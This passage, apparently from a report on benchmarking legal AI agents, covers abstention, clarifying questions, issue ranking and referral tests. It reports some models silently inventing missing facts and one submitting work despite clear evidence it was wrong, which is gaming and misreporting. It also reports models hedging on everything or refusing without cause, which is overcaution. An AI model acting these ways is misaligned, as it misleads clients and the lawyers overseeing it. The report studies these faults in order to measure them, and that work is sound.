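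Adding the principles reduced GPT-5 mini's error rate from 41.8% to 35.5% on the questions it answered without being forced. When forced guesses are included, it was wrong on about 55% of questions with or without the principles. The principles therefore helped the model choose which answers to withhold, but didn't make its answers more accurate overall. The model also withheld a larger share of its correct answers, giving 81% of them without being forced, down from 90%.

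Simply allowing the models to answer "I don't know" worked badly. Given that option, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. A small Llama model answered 0.2%.

Stronger warnings about errors made little difference. Under the original scoring, answering scores better than abstaining only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should raise that threshold to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered stayed at about 42%. When the researchers offered 40 points for abstaining, abstaining always scored higher than answering, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. A prompt that only warns the agent how serious a mistake would be is therefore unlikely to help a legal team much.

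With the same number of questions answered, a simple confidence cut-off gave GPT-5 mini a lower error rate than the full prompt did (32.3% compared with 35.5%), but the full prompt worked better for the Gemini and Llama models.

Training a model to abstain improves its answers more than its choice of which questions to leave unanswered. Using three models with about 7–8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to abstain with an untrained model whose low-confidence answers were withheld by an external program. The best version of the program sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the untrained model had got wrong 84.29% of the questions on which the trained model abstained, and 84.64% of those the program withheld. Training reduced errors mainly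 by improving the model's answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points on average.

The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and left abstention to an external program. The error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than with the strongest method of abstention training, and the researchers could still adjust the threshold for abstaining. By contrast, changing the reward for abstaining during training moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. But training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so a company should recheck its threshold whenever it changes the model.

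Legal training can make abstention worse. After Chae and colleagues trained two Qwen models further on legal text, the models answered more questions correctly when they had both documents but abstained less often when one was missing. Demir trained another Qwen model in two ways. The version trained on the correct answers was 74.9% accurate and made wrong picks in 38.1% of the items with no correct holding. The version trained to copy Jev's probabilities was only 63.8% accurate but made wrong picks in 31.2% of those items. A firm that cannot send client material to a vendor could run either version on its own hardware.

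### From multiple choice to legal research

Demir's test always lists "none" as an option, which reminds the model that it can abstain, a reminder that an agent writing a memo doesn't get. The model also can't search for the missing case or read the cited opinion in full, though a research agent could do both. The test covers only one kind of gap, whereas in practice a case may also come from the wrong jurisdiction or no longer be good law.

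The generative models were mostly small, inexpensive ones, and Demir ran those with adjustable reasoning at the lowest setting above none. Larger models with more time to reason may do better, but the evidence is mixed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

Models can do much better when they check a claim against the source. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, labelled as supported, refuted or not found. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy. Even when the models had the full opinion, they had more trouble detecting missing support than a direct contradiction.

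An evaluator can test an agent's research by asking it the same question with two versions of a database, one with the key case and one without. The evaluator must also remove later opinions that quote the case, because the agent could properly find the rule there. The agent might still remember the case from training. Gemini picked the right holding for 74% of a sample of Demir's items when given only a citation. If the agent cites the missing case from memory, the evaluator should record that separately from citing a substitute, and check whether the agent warned that it could not verify the case.

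The grader also needs a definition of abstention. Under the rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent that takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards has not abstained. An agent that sends an opposing lawyer a letter relying on the fax case would therefore fail, even if it later told its own lawyer about its doubts.

A grader that checked only exact citations would miss vague references to the law. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested four models on Taiwanese statutes. When the prompt allowed them to abstain from citing, three almost stopped naming exact articles, but 85.7% of their responses still relied on phrases such as "under the Civil Code".

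A blanket refusal is also a poor result. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. A model that declines to discuss the case without a citation fails, because the user needs to know that she joined the majority. Similarly, the landlord's lawyer needs to know where the agent searched, that it found no case on email, and how the fax case differs.

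## Testing the questions an agent asks when facts or instructions are incomplete

An agent may find all the relevant law and still lack a fact that only the client knows. Suppose a dismissed employee asks whether she can still bring a claim but does not say when her employer dismissed her. The limitation period runs from that date, so the agent cannot answer her question through legal research alone.

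Clients often leave out decisive facts. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 Chinese undergraduates two minutes to read the facts of a real civil case, then asked them to write to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Legal experts had identified two decisive facts in each case. The law students included 86.6% of these facts, and the other students included 68.1%.

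AI systems often fail to ask for missing information. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys reviewed chatbot advice on subjects such as immigration and foreclosure, and one fault they listed was that chatbots failed to gather necessary facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research from 2025 in which models supplied values for omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time.

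### Noticing, deciding and asking

To handle the employee's question well, an agent must notice that the date is missing and decide whether to ask for it or go ahead on a stated assumption. If it asks, it must ask a question that will get the date. Evaluators need to score these abilities separately because an agent can have one without the others. It may notice the gap and guess anyway, or decide to ask but send a vague request for "any further details".

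Some tests cover only one of the three. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests the choice of question, using non-legal reasoning problems that a model can solve by asking for at most one missing value. A test of "query sufficiency" in *Thomson* (2026) mainly measures noticing that information is missing. In one item, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the user does not say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. An LLM grader gives credit for each missing fact that the model names, asks about or makes its answer depend on, so the score cannot show whether the model would have asked.

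*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models notice missing facts in questions about US law. It uses 58 complete questions and 144 versions that lack important facts. Half of the ten models found no more than about 44% of the missing facts. Some models hedged on everything, while others made up the missing facts and answered without saying so. No model both flagged the gaps in the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

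### HiL-Bench and gaps that appear during the work

The most detailed test of when agents ask for help comes from software. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) started with 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve. None of the tasks involves legal work, but an evaluator could use the same method to build a legal test.

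Human annotators put three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that does not define "quick", 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictory instructions. Each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct result and have one definite answer that the agent could not guess or find in the files. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given the missing answers.

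The agent has its usual tools plus one that sends questions to a simulated colleague, a language model given a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a listed gap, the colleague returns the answer. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question".

Agents discover many of the gaps only by doing the work. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the description of a database task but not open the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could open the database. A legal evaluator could create a similar gap in the supplier contract by leaving the monthly fee blank in the order form. The agent would find it only when it tried to work out whether the liability cap equalled twelve months' fees.

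The score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall, applied here to questions and gaps:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose three agents work on a task with four gaps.

| Agent | Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely asks | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
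| Asks selectively | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks about everything | 40 | 4 | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The formula gives a low score whenever either figure is low, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. But a question about a gap the agent has already resolved still counts as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating its good questions. A legal evaluator should count repeats as needless.

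The table shows the results on the database tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
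| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |

Gemini and Claude found similar shares of the gaps, but Gemini asked many more irrelevant questions. The GPT models rarely asked any. None of the four models passed more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information.

The pass rates somewhat exaggerate the weakness, because a model must resolve every gap to pass. A model with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 41% of attempts. Newer models may also do much better. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, which passed 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4.

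The failures are a reason to score whether an agent notices a problem separately from whether it asks about it. An LLM grader judged that Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or invented information in 20 of its failed database runs. In eight of those, the model could have asked for help but submitted its work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong.

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to 1 more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, it asked more precise questions, found more gaps and passed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests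 the skill is partly general, but nobody has shown that it carries over to legal work.

### Interviewing a simulated client

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a whole legal consultation. Twenty-five legal annotators used court opinions to prepare 461 cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law. They wrote two versions of the facts for each case. The first gives the client's beliefs in everyday language, and the second gives the court's findings and its reasons for rejecting or correcting those beliefs. A language model plays the client using only the first version. The model being tested plays the lawyer and can question the client for up to ten turns before submitting a memo.

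Each case runs four times, once with each style of client. A cooperative client volunteers information, and a dependent one defers to the lawyer and is unsure what matters. A withdrawn client gives short, reluctant answers, while an adversarial one challenges the lawyer.

A panel of LLM graders then scores the dialogue and the memo. The inquiry score measures how many of the experts' listed questions for the case the model asked, and fact coverage measures how many of the case's facts it collected. Other scores measure whether the memo corrects the client's mistaken beliefs, addresses the legal issues and makes only claims that the consultation supports. Legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of a sample of 422 rubric items.

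GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. It covered 83.7% of the facts but met only 57.6% of the criteria for questions, and it averaged 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The gap was larger for GLM-5.1, which covered 76.6% of the facts and met 36.0% of the criteria for questions. A memo can therefore contain most of the facts even if the model asked few of the questions a lawyer would ask, so an evaluator who read only the memo would overrate the interview.

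In one case, a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients caused less difficulty, perhaps because clients who argue also reveal information. With a withdrawn client in a dispute over an online report, Kimi K2.6 treated unanswered questions as if the answers favoured the client. A test with only cooperative clients would not reveal this fault.

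*PLawBench* has a simpler consultation task based on Chinese law. The user gives a vague or emotional account, such as a claim of fraud when the facts do not meet the legal definition. Each rubric item covers a decisive fact that the user left out and the model must ask about. The user never replies, so the task tests whether the model asks the right questions but not whether it follows up on the answers.

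### Whether better questions lead to better predictions

LexPilot measures what an agent's questions achieve. It uses 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 for each of 36 types of claim, with two consultations written for each judgment. One contains the facts needed to predict the court's decision, and the other omits some of them. A language model plays the client and answers the agent's questions from the facts of the case.

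In the first of *LexPilot*'s three tasks, models are told to predict the outcome if the facts are sufficient and otherwise to ask one question. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest overall score, recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations but only 61% of the complete ones, so it asked an unnecessary question in the other 39%. Because the prompt sets out both options, the result does not show how often a model would ask without being told that it could.

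In the detail-completion task, models are told that a key fact is missing and instructed to ask about it, so the task measures the quality of their questions and not whether they decide to ask. A model passes a case if at least one of its questions over two rounds is relevant to the dispute and answerable from the case facts. Even on this lenient test, Opus 5 passed only 74% of cases. The legal model LegalOne-8B was better than five larger general models at recognising incomplete consultations but worse than most of them at asking useful questions, which is further evidence that these are different abilities.

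In the last task, models predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score most. The table compares predictions made without questions, after up to three rounds of questions with different clients, and from the complete consultation.

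| Model | No questions | Cooperative client | Client delays answering | Client corrects an earlier answer | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Asking questions improved the predictions of eight of the ten models, but on average they still scored about 24% lower than with the complete facts. The losses with less helpful clients were large compared with what the models gained by asking, although the researchers describe these losses as limited. When a client gave a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrected it, the models lost between 56% and 86% of the gain, even though they didn't have to spot the mistake.

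An agent can perform worse after asking bad questions than after asking none. In a separate experiment, the researchers constructed dialogues in which the questions either recovered the missing facts or avoided them. Opus 5 scored 0.56 after the useful questions, 0.39 after the others, and 0.43 when it asked nothing. The other two models followed the same pattern. These results show why counting questions is not enough, but because the dialogues were artificial, they do not show how often models ask such questions unprompted.

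### Scoring the missing dismissal date

Suppose the employee has 90 days from her dismissal to bring a claim and writes to the agent on 1 June. The table shows how four possible replies score on the three abilities.

| Reply | Notices the gap | Chooses well | Asks a useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks: "On what date did your employment end?" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Assumes silently: "Yes, you can still bring a claim." | Fail | Fail | Fail |
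| Assumes openly: "Assuming your employer dismissed you in May, you can still bring a claim." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Answers conditionally: "You have 90 days from the end of your employment. If it ended before 3 March, you are probably too late." | Pass | Pass | Not scored |

Stating the assumption openly is much better than making it silently, because the employee can see it and correct it. It still fails here, since she could give the date in seconds and might lose her claim if the assumption is wrong. The conditional answer passes because she can apply it to her own case. It needs to include the 90-day rule as well as the March date, because that date will be out of date by the next morning. The best reply would give the conditional answer and ask for the date.

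Existing benchmarks would score these replies differently. Ask-F1 gives credit only for questions, so the conditional answer would earn nothing. The query-sufficiency test in *Thomson* would give the same answer full credit for identifying the missing date. LexPilot ranks conditional advice below a plain statement that the facts are insufficient, although the conditional advice may be more useful to the employee. An evaluator should specify in the written standard how to score conditional answers before scoring any replies.

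The same researchers classified three models' replies to incomplete consultations in a similar way. The models predicted the outcome anyway in 34–41% of cases and gave general advice that ignored the missing information in 20–32%. They gave conditional advice in 27–35% and said the information was insufficient in only 4–7%.

Stating an assumption is sometimes better than asking a question. Suppose a question costs $20 in time and delay, and the client would correct a wrong assumption 80% of the time if the agent stated it. The agent is 90% sure of the dismissal date, and a mistake would lose a claim worth $30,000. The expected cost of assuming the date is $3,000 if the agent doesn't tell the client and $600 if it does, so it should ask. If the agent is instead 90% sure of the employee's job title in a draft letter, and a mistake would cost $100 to fix, the expected cost is $10 for an unstated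 assumption and $2 for a stated one, so the agent should state its assumption and carry on.

The test also needs a matched version in which the file includes the dismissal letter, which gives the date. An agent that asks for the date in that version has not read the file, and its question should count as unnecessary.

### Scores that encourage needless questions

Some scores favour asking too much. *Thomson* uses F2, which gives more weight to finding missing facts than to avoiding false alarms:

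F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

In the goat case, suppose one model identifies both missing facts but also lists six that do not matter, while another identifies only the missing state. Ask-F1, which weights precision and recall equally, scores the first model 40% and the second 67%. F2 gives recall more weight and reverses the order, with scores of 63% and 56%. F2 may suit a case in which one missing fact could defeat the claim, but the evaluator should choose the weighting deliberately and report precision and recall with the combined score.

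The training reward in HiL-Bench also tends to encourage unnecessary questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%. A lawyer working with an agent trained to ask at that threshold could receive five or six useless questions for every useful one. Every task also contains at least three gaps, so the model never learns what to do when nothing is missing.

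*DLawBench* has no precision score for questions, so the ten-turn limit is the main restraint on unnecessary ones. LexPilot's complete consultations are a better check for unnecessary questions, because they are designed so that the agent doesn't need to ask for more facts.

Graders can also be too strict about questions. In HiL-Bench, any question that does not target a listed gap counts against the agent, but a lawyer may have good reason to ask about a gap that isn't listed. For example, the employee's agent might sensibly ask whether she has appealed against the dismissal. A lawyer should review such a question before it is marked as needless, and add it to the accepted list if it could change the advice.

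A question can harm a client as well as waste time. One attorney in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* objected that a chatbot had put an immigration client at risk by asking for sensitive information without the confidentiality that protects conversations with a lawyer. Evaluators should therefore penalise questions that seek more personal information than the advice requires, even if the answers would be relevant.

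### Real clients and other legal systems

Simulated clients are easier to interview than real ones. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench gives the exact answer once the agent asks the right question. LexPilot's standard client answers promptly and truthfully, and in a check of 72 cases it gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94% of direct questions. A real employee may not remember the date, may confuse her last day at work with the day she received the letter, or may hide a fact that embarrasses her. *DLawBench* is more realistic because its clients have four different styles, but each client keeps one style throughout, whereas a real client may talk freely about pay and become evasive about misconduct.

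Basing cases on court judgments also limits which questions count, because the answer key consists of the facts the court decided mattered. In a real first interview, nobody knows whether the dispute will depend on the date, the contract or a witness, so a careful lawyer asks about all three. The benchmark also contains no disputes that settled or that a client dropped after good advice.

Most of the evidence from simulated legal consultations concerns Chinese law. PLawBench and LexPilot use only Chinese law, as do more than half of DLawBench's cases. DLawBench's American cases come from federal courts, although state courts handle most divorces and evictions. InsufficiencyBench covers 24 US jurisdictions, but it scores answers to single questions, not interviews. The decisive facts depend on local law, so a model that asks the right questions about a dismissal in China may not ask the right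 ones about a dismissal in Ohio.

These legal benchmarks also focus on people seeking advice about a dispute. An agent reviewing the supplier contract would more often question a company lawyer, who knows the business but has little time and may answer three questions with one line. A company can build a test from its closed matters by listing the points its lawyers had to clarify and using their replies as the simulated answers. It should also have a lawyer answer the agent's questions in a sample of matters, and check whether the agent does as well with the lawyer as with the simulation.

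## Testing how an agent ranks issues and where it sends them

A client plans to buy a company and asks an agent to review the company's files. The agent finds five issues. The company's largest customer, which brings in 40% of revenue, can end its contract if the company changes owner without the customer's consent. A former supplier has sued, and the office lease needs the landlord's approval. One contract gives an old address for notices, and another lacks a countersignature. The agent describes all five correctly but ranks the customer's consent requirement fourth, below the old address. A partner who reads only the first page could miss it and let the client sign without the customer's consent.

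A rubric that only lists the required issues, like those for Vals AI's legal research benchmark, would give this memo full marks. Such a rubric suits a research question with one answer, but not a memo on five issues.

Selecting issues is also different from ordering them, since an agent could leave out every irrelevant fact and still put the relevant ones in the wrong order. Percipient's *New Study* (2026) describes a benchmark in which experienced attorneys graded memos, coverage opinions and redlines without knowing which model wrote them. Nine of the ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review, but scores on insurance coverage analysis differed by as much as 37 points. Percipient, which sells legal technology and services, also says that models varied substantially in how well they ignored irrelevant facts and focused on the issues that mattered, but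 its announcement gives no figures for this.

### Importance, urgency and recipient

An issue's importance is the harm it could do if nobody dealt with it. Its urgency depends on how soon someone must act to prevent that harm, and the right recipient is the person who can act. An evaluator should label all three for each issue, because one often can't be inferred from the others.

| Issue | Importance | Urgency | Recipient |
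|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's consent, with signing two months away | High | Medium, since the customer may take weeks to reply | Lawyer leading the deal |
| $3,000 software subscription that renews unless the company gives notice by Friday | Low | High | Manager responsible for the software |
| $500,000 claim that expires tomorrow | High | High | Company lawyer |
| Old address for notices | Low | Low | Paralegal preparing the final documents |

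The subscription is only a $3,000 expense, but it has a Friday deadline. An agent that gives each issue a single priority must either rank it above the more important consent or rank it low and miss the deadline. The agent can avoid this by ordering the memo by importance and adding a separate list of dates. The evaluator scores the order and the list separately.

An issue's urgency depends on how long the work will take as well as when it is due. A court filing due in ten days that takes eight days to prepare is more urgent than a form due in five days that takes an hour, because the filing leaves two days to spare and the form leaves almost five. The evaluator should therefore label each issue with the latest date someone could safely start work on it.

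Legal difficulty is also a poor guide to urgency. A tenant's response to an eviction case may raise no hard question of law, but missing the deadline often leads to a default judgment and a lock-out, according to *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026). An agent that ranked cases by how much legal analysis they needed would put this tenant's case near the bottom.

Matched pairs of files can show whether an agent judges importance separately from urgency. For example, the client might be due to sign in two months in one version and on Thursday in the other. In the Thursday version, the agent should move the customer's consent up its list of dates without changing its rating of the harm. If the harm rating also rises, the agent is probably treating a close deadline as a sign of a serious problem.

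### Measuring the order of a memo

To score the order, the evaluator gives each issue a weight. Suppose lawyers weight the consent at 8, the lawsuit at 4, the lease at 2, and the notice address and countersignature at 1 each. Weighted recall is the total weight of the issues the agent found divided by the total weight of all the issues. An agent that missed only the consent would have a weighted recall of 50%, compared with an ordinary recall of 80%, which counts every issue equally.

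Weighted recall still ignores the order. The agent in the example found everything, so it scores 100% on both measures. A simple remedy is to calculate how much of the available weight the agent put in its first few items:

share captured in the first k items = weight of the agent's first k items ÷ weight of the k heaviest issues

The agent's first three items have weights of 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. The three heaviest issues add up to 14, so the agent captured 50%. The score depends heavily on k. The agent also scores 50% on its first item and on its first two, but 100% on its first four, because it ranked the consent fourth. The evaluator should set k before seeing any results, based on how many items the reader is likely to read.

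A ranking score avoids a sharp cut-off by giving each issue less credit the further down it appears. The usual version, which researchers developed to evaluate search engines, is called normalised discounted cumulative gain. It divides the weight of the issue in position i by log₂(i + 1) and adds up the results:

DCG = Σ weight in position i ÷ log₂(i + 1)

ranking score = DCG of the agent's order ÷ DCG of the best order

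| Position | Divisor | Agent's issue (weight) | Agent's credit | Best order (weight) | Best credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Lawsuit (4) | 4.0 | Consent (8) | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Lease (2) | 1.3 | Lawsuit (4) | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.00 | Notice address (1) | 0.5 | Lease (2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.32 | Consent (8) | 3.4 | Notice address (1) | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.58 | Countersignature (1) | 0.4 | Countersignature (1) | 0.4 |
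| Total | | | 9.6 | | 12.3 |

The agent's ranking score of 78% is only two percentage points above the 76% that a random ordering of the five issues would score on average. Even the worst possible order would score 60%. An evaluator who publishes the agent's score should publish the random and worst scores beside it.

Neither ranking measure can replace recall, as three other memos on the same files show.

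| Memo | Recall | Weighted recall | Captured in first three | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five issues, consent fourth | 100% | 100% | 50% | 78% |
| All five issues, best order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Consent and lawsuit only | 40% | 75% | 86% | 85% |
| Everything except the consent, otherwise in order | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The memo with only two issues scores better than the complete but badly ordered one on both ranking measures. It may well be the better memo for a partner with five minutes before a call, but it would be a poor basis for signing because it leaves out the lease.

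The results also depend on the weights. If the lawyers had weighted the consent at 20, the first three items in the badly ordered memo would have captured only 27% of the available weight. Comparing the issues in pairs requires no exact weights. Five issues make ten pairs, and nine of them have a right order, because the two minor issues are equal. The agent orders three of the nine wrongly, all involving the consent, so it gets 67% right. However, this method penalises every wrongly ordered pair equally, including a swap of the lease and the notice address.

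No weight can fully reflect the importance of an issue that could stop the deal. Giving the customer's consent a weight of 8 implies that eight minor issues together deserve as much attention, which no partner would accept. The evaluator should add a pass-or-fail criterion for such issues, for example "The opening paragraph states that the client should not sign without the customer's consent."

The evaluator also has to define an issue's position in a memo. The memo might mention "certain third-party consents" in its first line and explain the problem on page eleven. The fairest rule is to use the first place where the reader learns what could go wrong. False alarms should count as items with a weight of zero, because each one pushes a real issue further down. If the agent splits one lease problem across three headings, the grader should merge them before scoring.

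An agent might also report issues in the order it read the files. To check, the evaluator can move the customer contract from the first folder to the last and run the task again. For a larger check, the evaluator can give several lawyers two minutes to read the memo and then ask what they would tell the client. If most of them don't mention the consent, the memo has failed, whatever its ranking score.

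### Sorting a queue of matters

Legal teams also rank whole matters, for example when a company lawyer has a hundred contracts waiting or a legal aid office has a hundred callers. In its work on housing intake, the Stanford Legal Design Lab identified checking income eligibility and sorting cases by type as well suited to automation. But cases of the same type can differ in urgency. One caller with an "eviction" case may have a hearing tomorrow, while another may only have received an angry text from the landlord.

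An agent usually sorts a queue into a few categories, and some sorting mistakes are much more serious than others. A penalty table makes those differences explicit. The figures here are illustrative, and a legal team should set its own.

| Right category | Agent chooses "today" | Agent chooses "this week" | Agent chooses "routine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| This week | 1 | 0 | 4 |
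| Routine | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two agents sort the same 100 matters, of which 5 belong in "today", 20 in "this week" and 75 in "routine".

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| "Today" matters placed correctly | 4 | 2 |
| "Today" matters placed in "this week" | 0 | 1 |
| "Today" matters placed in "routine" | 1 | 2 |
| "This week" matters misplaced | 4, all in "today" | 2, both in "routine" |
| "Routine" matters misplaced | 15, all in "this week" | 0 |
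| Accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Total penalty | 39 | 53 |

Agent D is more accurate because it handles the routine matters perfectly, but it leaves two people with urgent problems at the back of the queue.

A fixed penalty understates the harm from marking too many matters as urgent. An agent that put all 100 in "today" would have a penalty of 170. If the lawyer can handle 20 matters a day and has no other guide to their order, she would on average reach only one of the five urgent ones that day. Agent C's sorting would give her eight matters in "today", and she would reach all four of the urgent ones among them. The evaluator can measure this harm by replaying a past queue in the agent's order, at the team's actual pace, and counting the missed deadlines. Replaying the same queue sorted only by stated deadline shows whether the agent does better than a spreadsheet would.

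Priority also matters within a single escalation. An agent that sends the general counsel nine decisions in one message should start with the one she must make today.

### Referring people to local services

For many people, a referral is most of the help they get. The Stanford Legal Design Lab describes triage on a legal aid hotline as a five- to ten-minute call or chat, mostly for screening and referral, compared with 40–200 hours for full representation. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that legal benchmark research often assumes language models can improve access to justice. For someone who needs a lawyer, whether a model improves access depends partly on whether it can name one who will take the case.

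Vals AI and its partner NextLadder Ventures tested this on 23 AI models. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported the results in November 2026, while the two organisations were still preparing their full report. Vals AI and NextLadder worked with legal aid experts to write 504 scenarios about civil legal problems in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. The published results cover half of these scenarios, and the other 252 are reserved for private validation. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated grader, Decider v1.2, scored each conversation against rubrics written by experts.

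The models met 78–87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30–50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help centre. Of the 23 systems, 21 mentioned a national directory in at least 70% of their final responses. Vals AI's experts cautioned that a directory may leave users to work out which listed programme serves their area.

Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest overall, at 76.37%, though its lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Wonder Full was within the margin of error. No system reached 80%, the level Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

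A single threshold of this kind could still pass a system that makes poor referrals. Suppose a system meets 85% of the explanatory criteria and 40% of the referral criteria. It scores 76% and fails if referral accounts for a fifth of the rubric, but scores 80.5% and passes if referral accounts for a tenth. Evaluators should therefore set a separate minimum for referral.

An evaluator cannot tell from the scores why the referrals were weak. The model may fail to ask where the user lives, fail to find the right service, or find it and recommend a directory anyway. To separate these causes, the evaluator can rerun the scenarios with the user's county in the opening message, and then again with a list of local services attached. If the referrals improve only with the list, the model was failing to find the right service.

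Recommending a directory can be sensible because local services change their hours, limit the cases they take and run out of money. A tenant with three days left may lose a day by calling an office that doesn't serve her county. Even the right office may turn her away. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, in which legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests for help. The best reply would name a service that covers the tenant's county and takes eviction cases, give the directory as a fallback and state her deadline. A rubric should score a directory alone below that reply but above a referral to the wrong office.

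The benchmark measures whether the models met the experts' criteria, not whether anyone found a lawyer or resolved a dispute. To measure whether people could find a lawyer, a legal aid organisation could call the recommended services with the facts of each scenario and record how many would accept the case.

An agent working for a company has an easier task, because the playbook can name the recipient of each escalation. The 30–50% range is therefore a poor guide to how such an agent would perform. But a note that reads "Legal should review this" is like a referral to a national directory, because it leaves a manager to find out which lawyer handles the matter. The criterion should require the agent to send the question to the named person who can answer it.

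### Collecting lawyers' own rankings

All these measures need a reference order, which an evaluator may have to collect. Neither EconoTimes nor Percipient's announcement reports how closely lawyers agreed on which issue should come first or which matter was most urgent. As with the act-or-escalate labels, whoever writes the test matter should not set the weights alone.

The evaluator should give several lawyers the same list of issues, along with the client's goals and the date of the work. With the list supplied, a lawyer who would have overlooked the lease can still say where it belongs. Each lawyer should work alone, without seeing the agent's ranking, and get the issues in a different random order.

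The lawyers then answer a separate question for each label. For importance, they can divide 100 points among the issues, and the median score for each issue becomes its weight. For urgency, they should give the latest safe date to start work, because a date is easier to compare and check than a rating from 1 to 5. For the recipient, they name a person or role. Staff who run an intake desk may be better judges of urgency than senior litigators, so a test of intake should include them.

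Suppose five lawyers all rank the customer's consent first, but three rank the lawsuit second and two rank the lease second. The evaluator should keep every pair involving the consent and drop the pair of the lawsuit and the lease, so that the agent loses no marks for a choice on which competent lawyers differ. The agent in the example would then be scored on eight pairs instead of nine, and would still get three wrong.

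If the issues come from a closed matter, the lawyers should rank them without knowing how it ended.

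## Using lawyers' judgements as the standard

A playbook can settle whether an agent may accept a liability cap, but not which of two escalation notes will better help the general counsel decide what to do about the cap. For questions like the second, the standard has to come from lawyers' judgements. An evaluator can collect these by rubric scoring, in which a lawyer marks one piece of work against a list of criteria, or by pairwise comparison, in which a lawyer reads two pieces of work and says which is better.

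Suppose note A opens with the decision the general counsel has to make and explains the risk in three sentences. Note B contains the same facts but starts with a page on the history of the negotiation. If the rubric covers only the size of the cap, the playbook limit and the reply date, both notes get full marks. A lawyer who compared them would probably choose A, but the evaluator could not tell why from the choice alone.

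### Turning comparisons into scores

Evaluators usually convert wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score, θ, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^θA ÷ (e^θA + e^θB)

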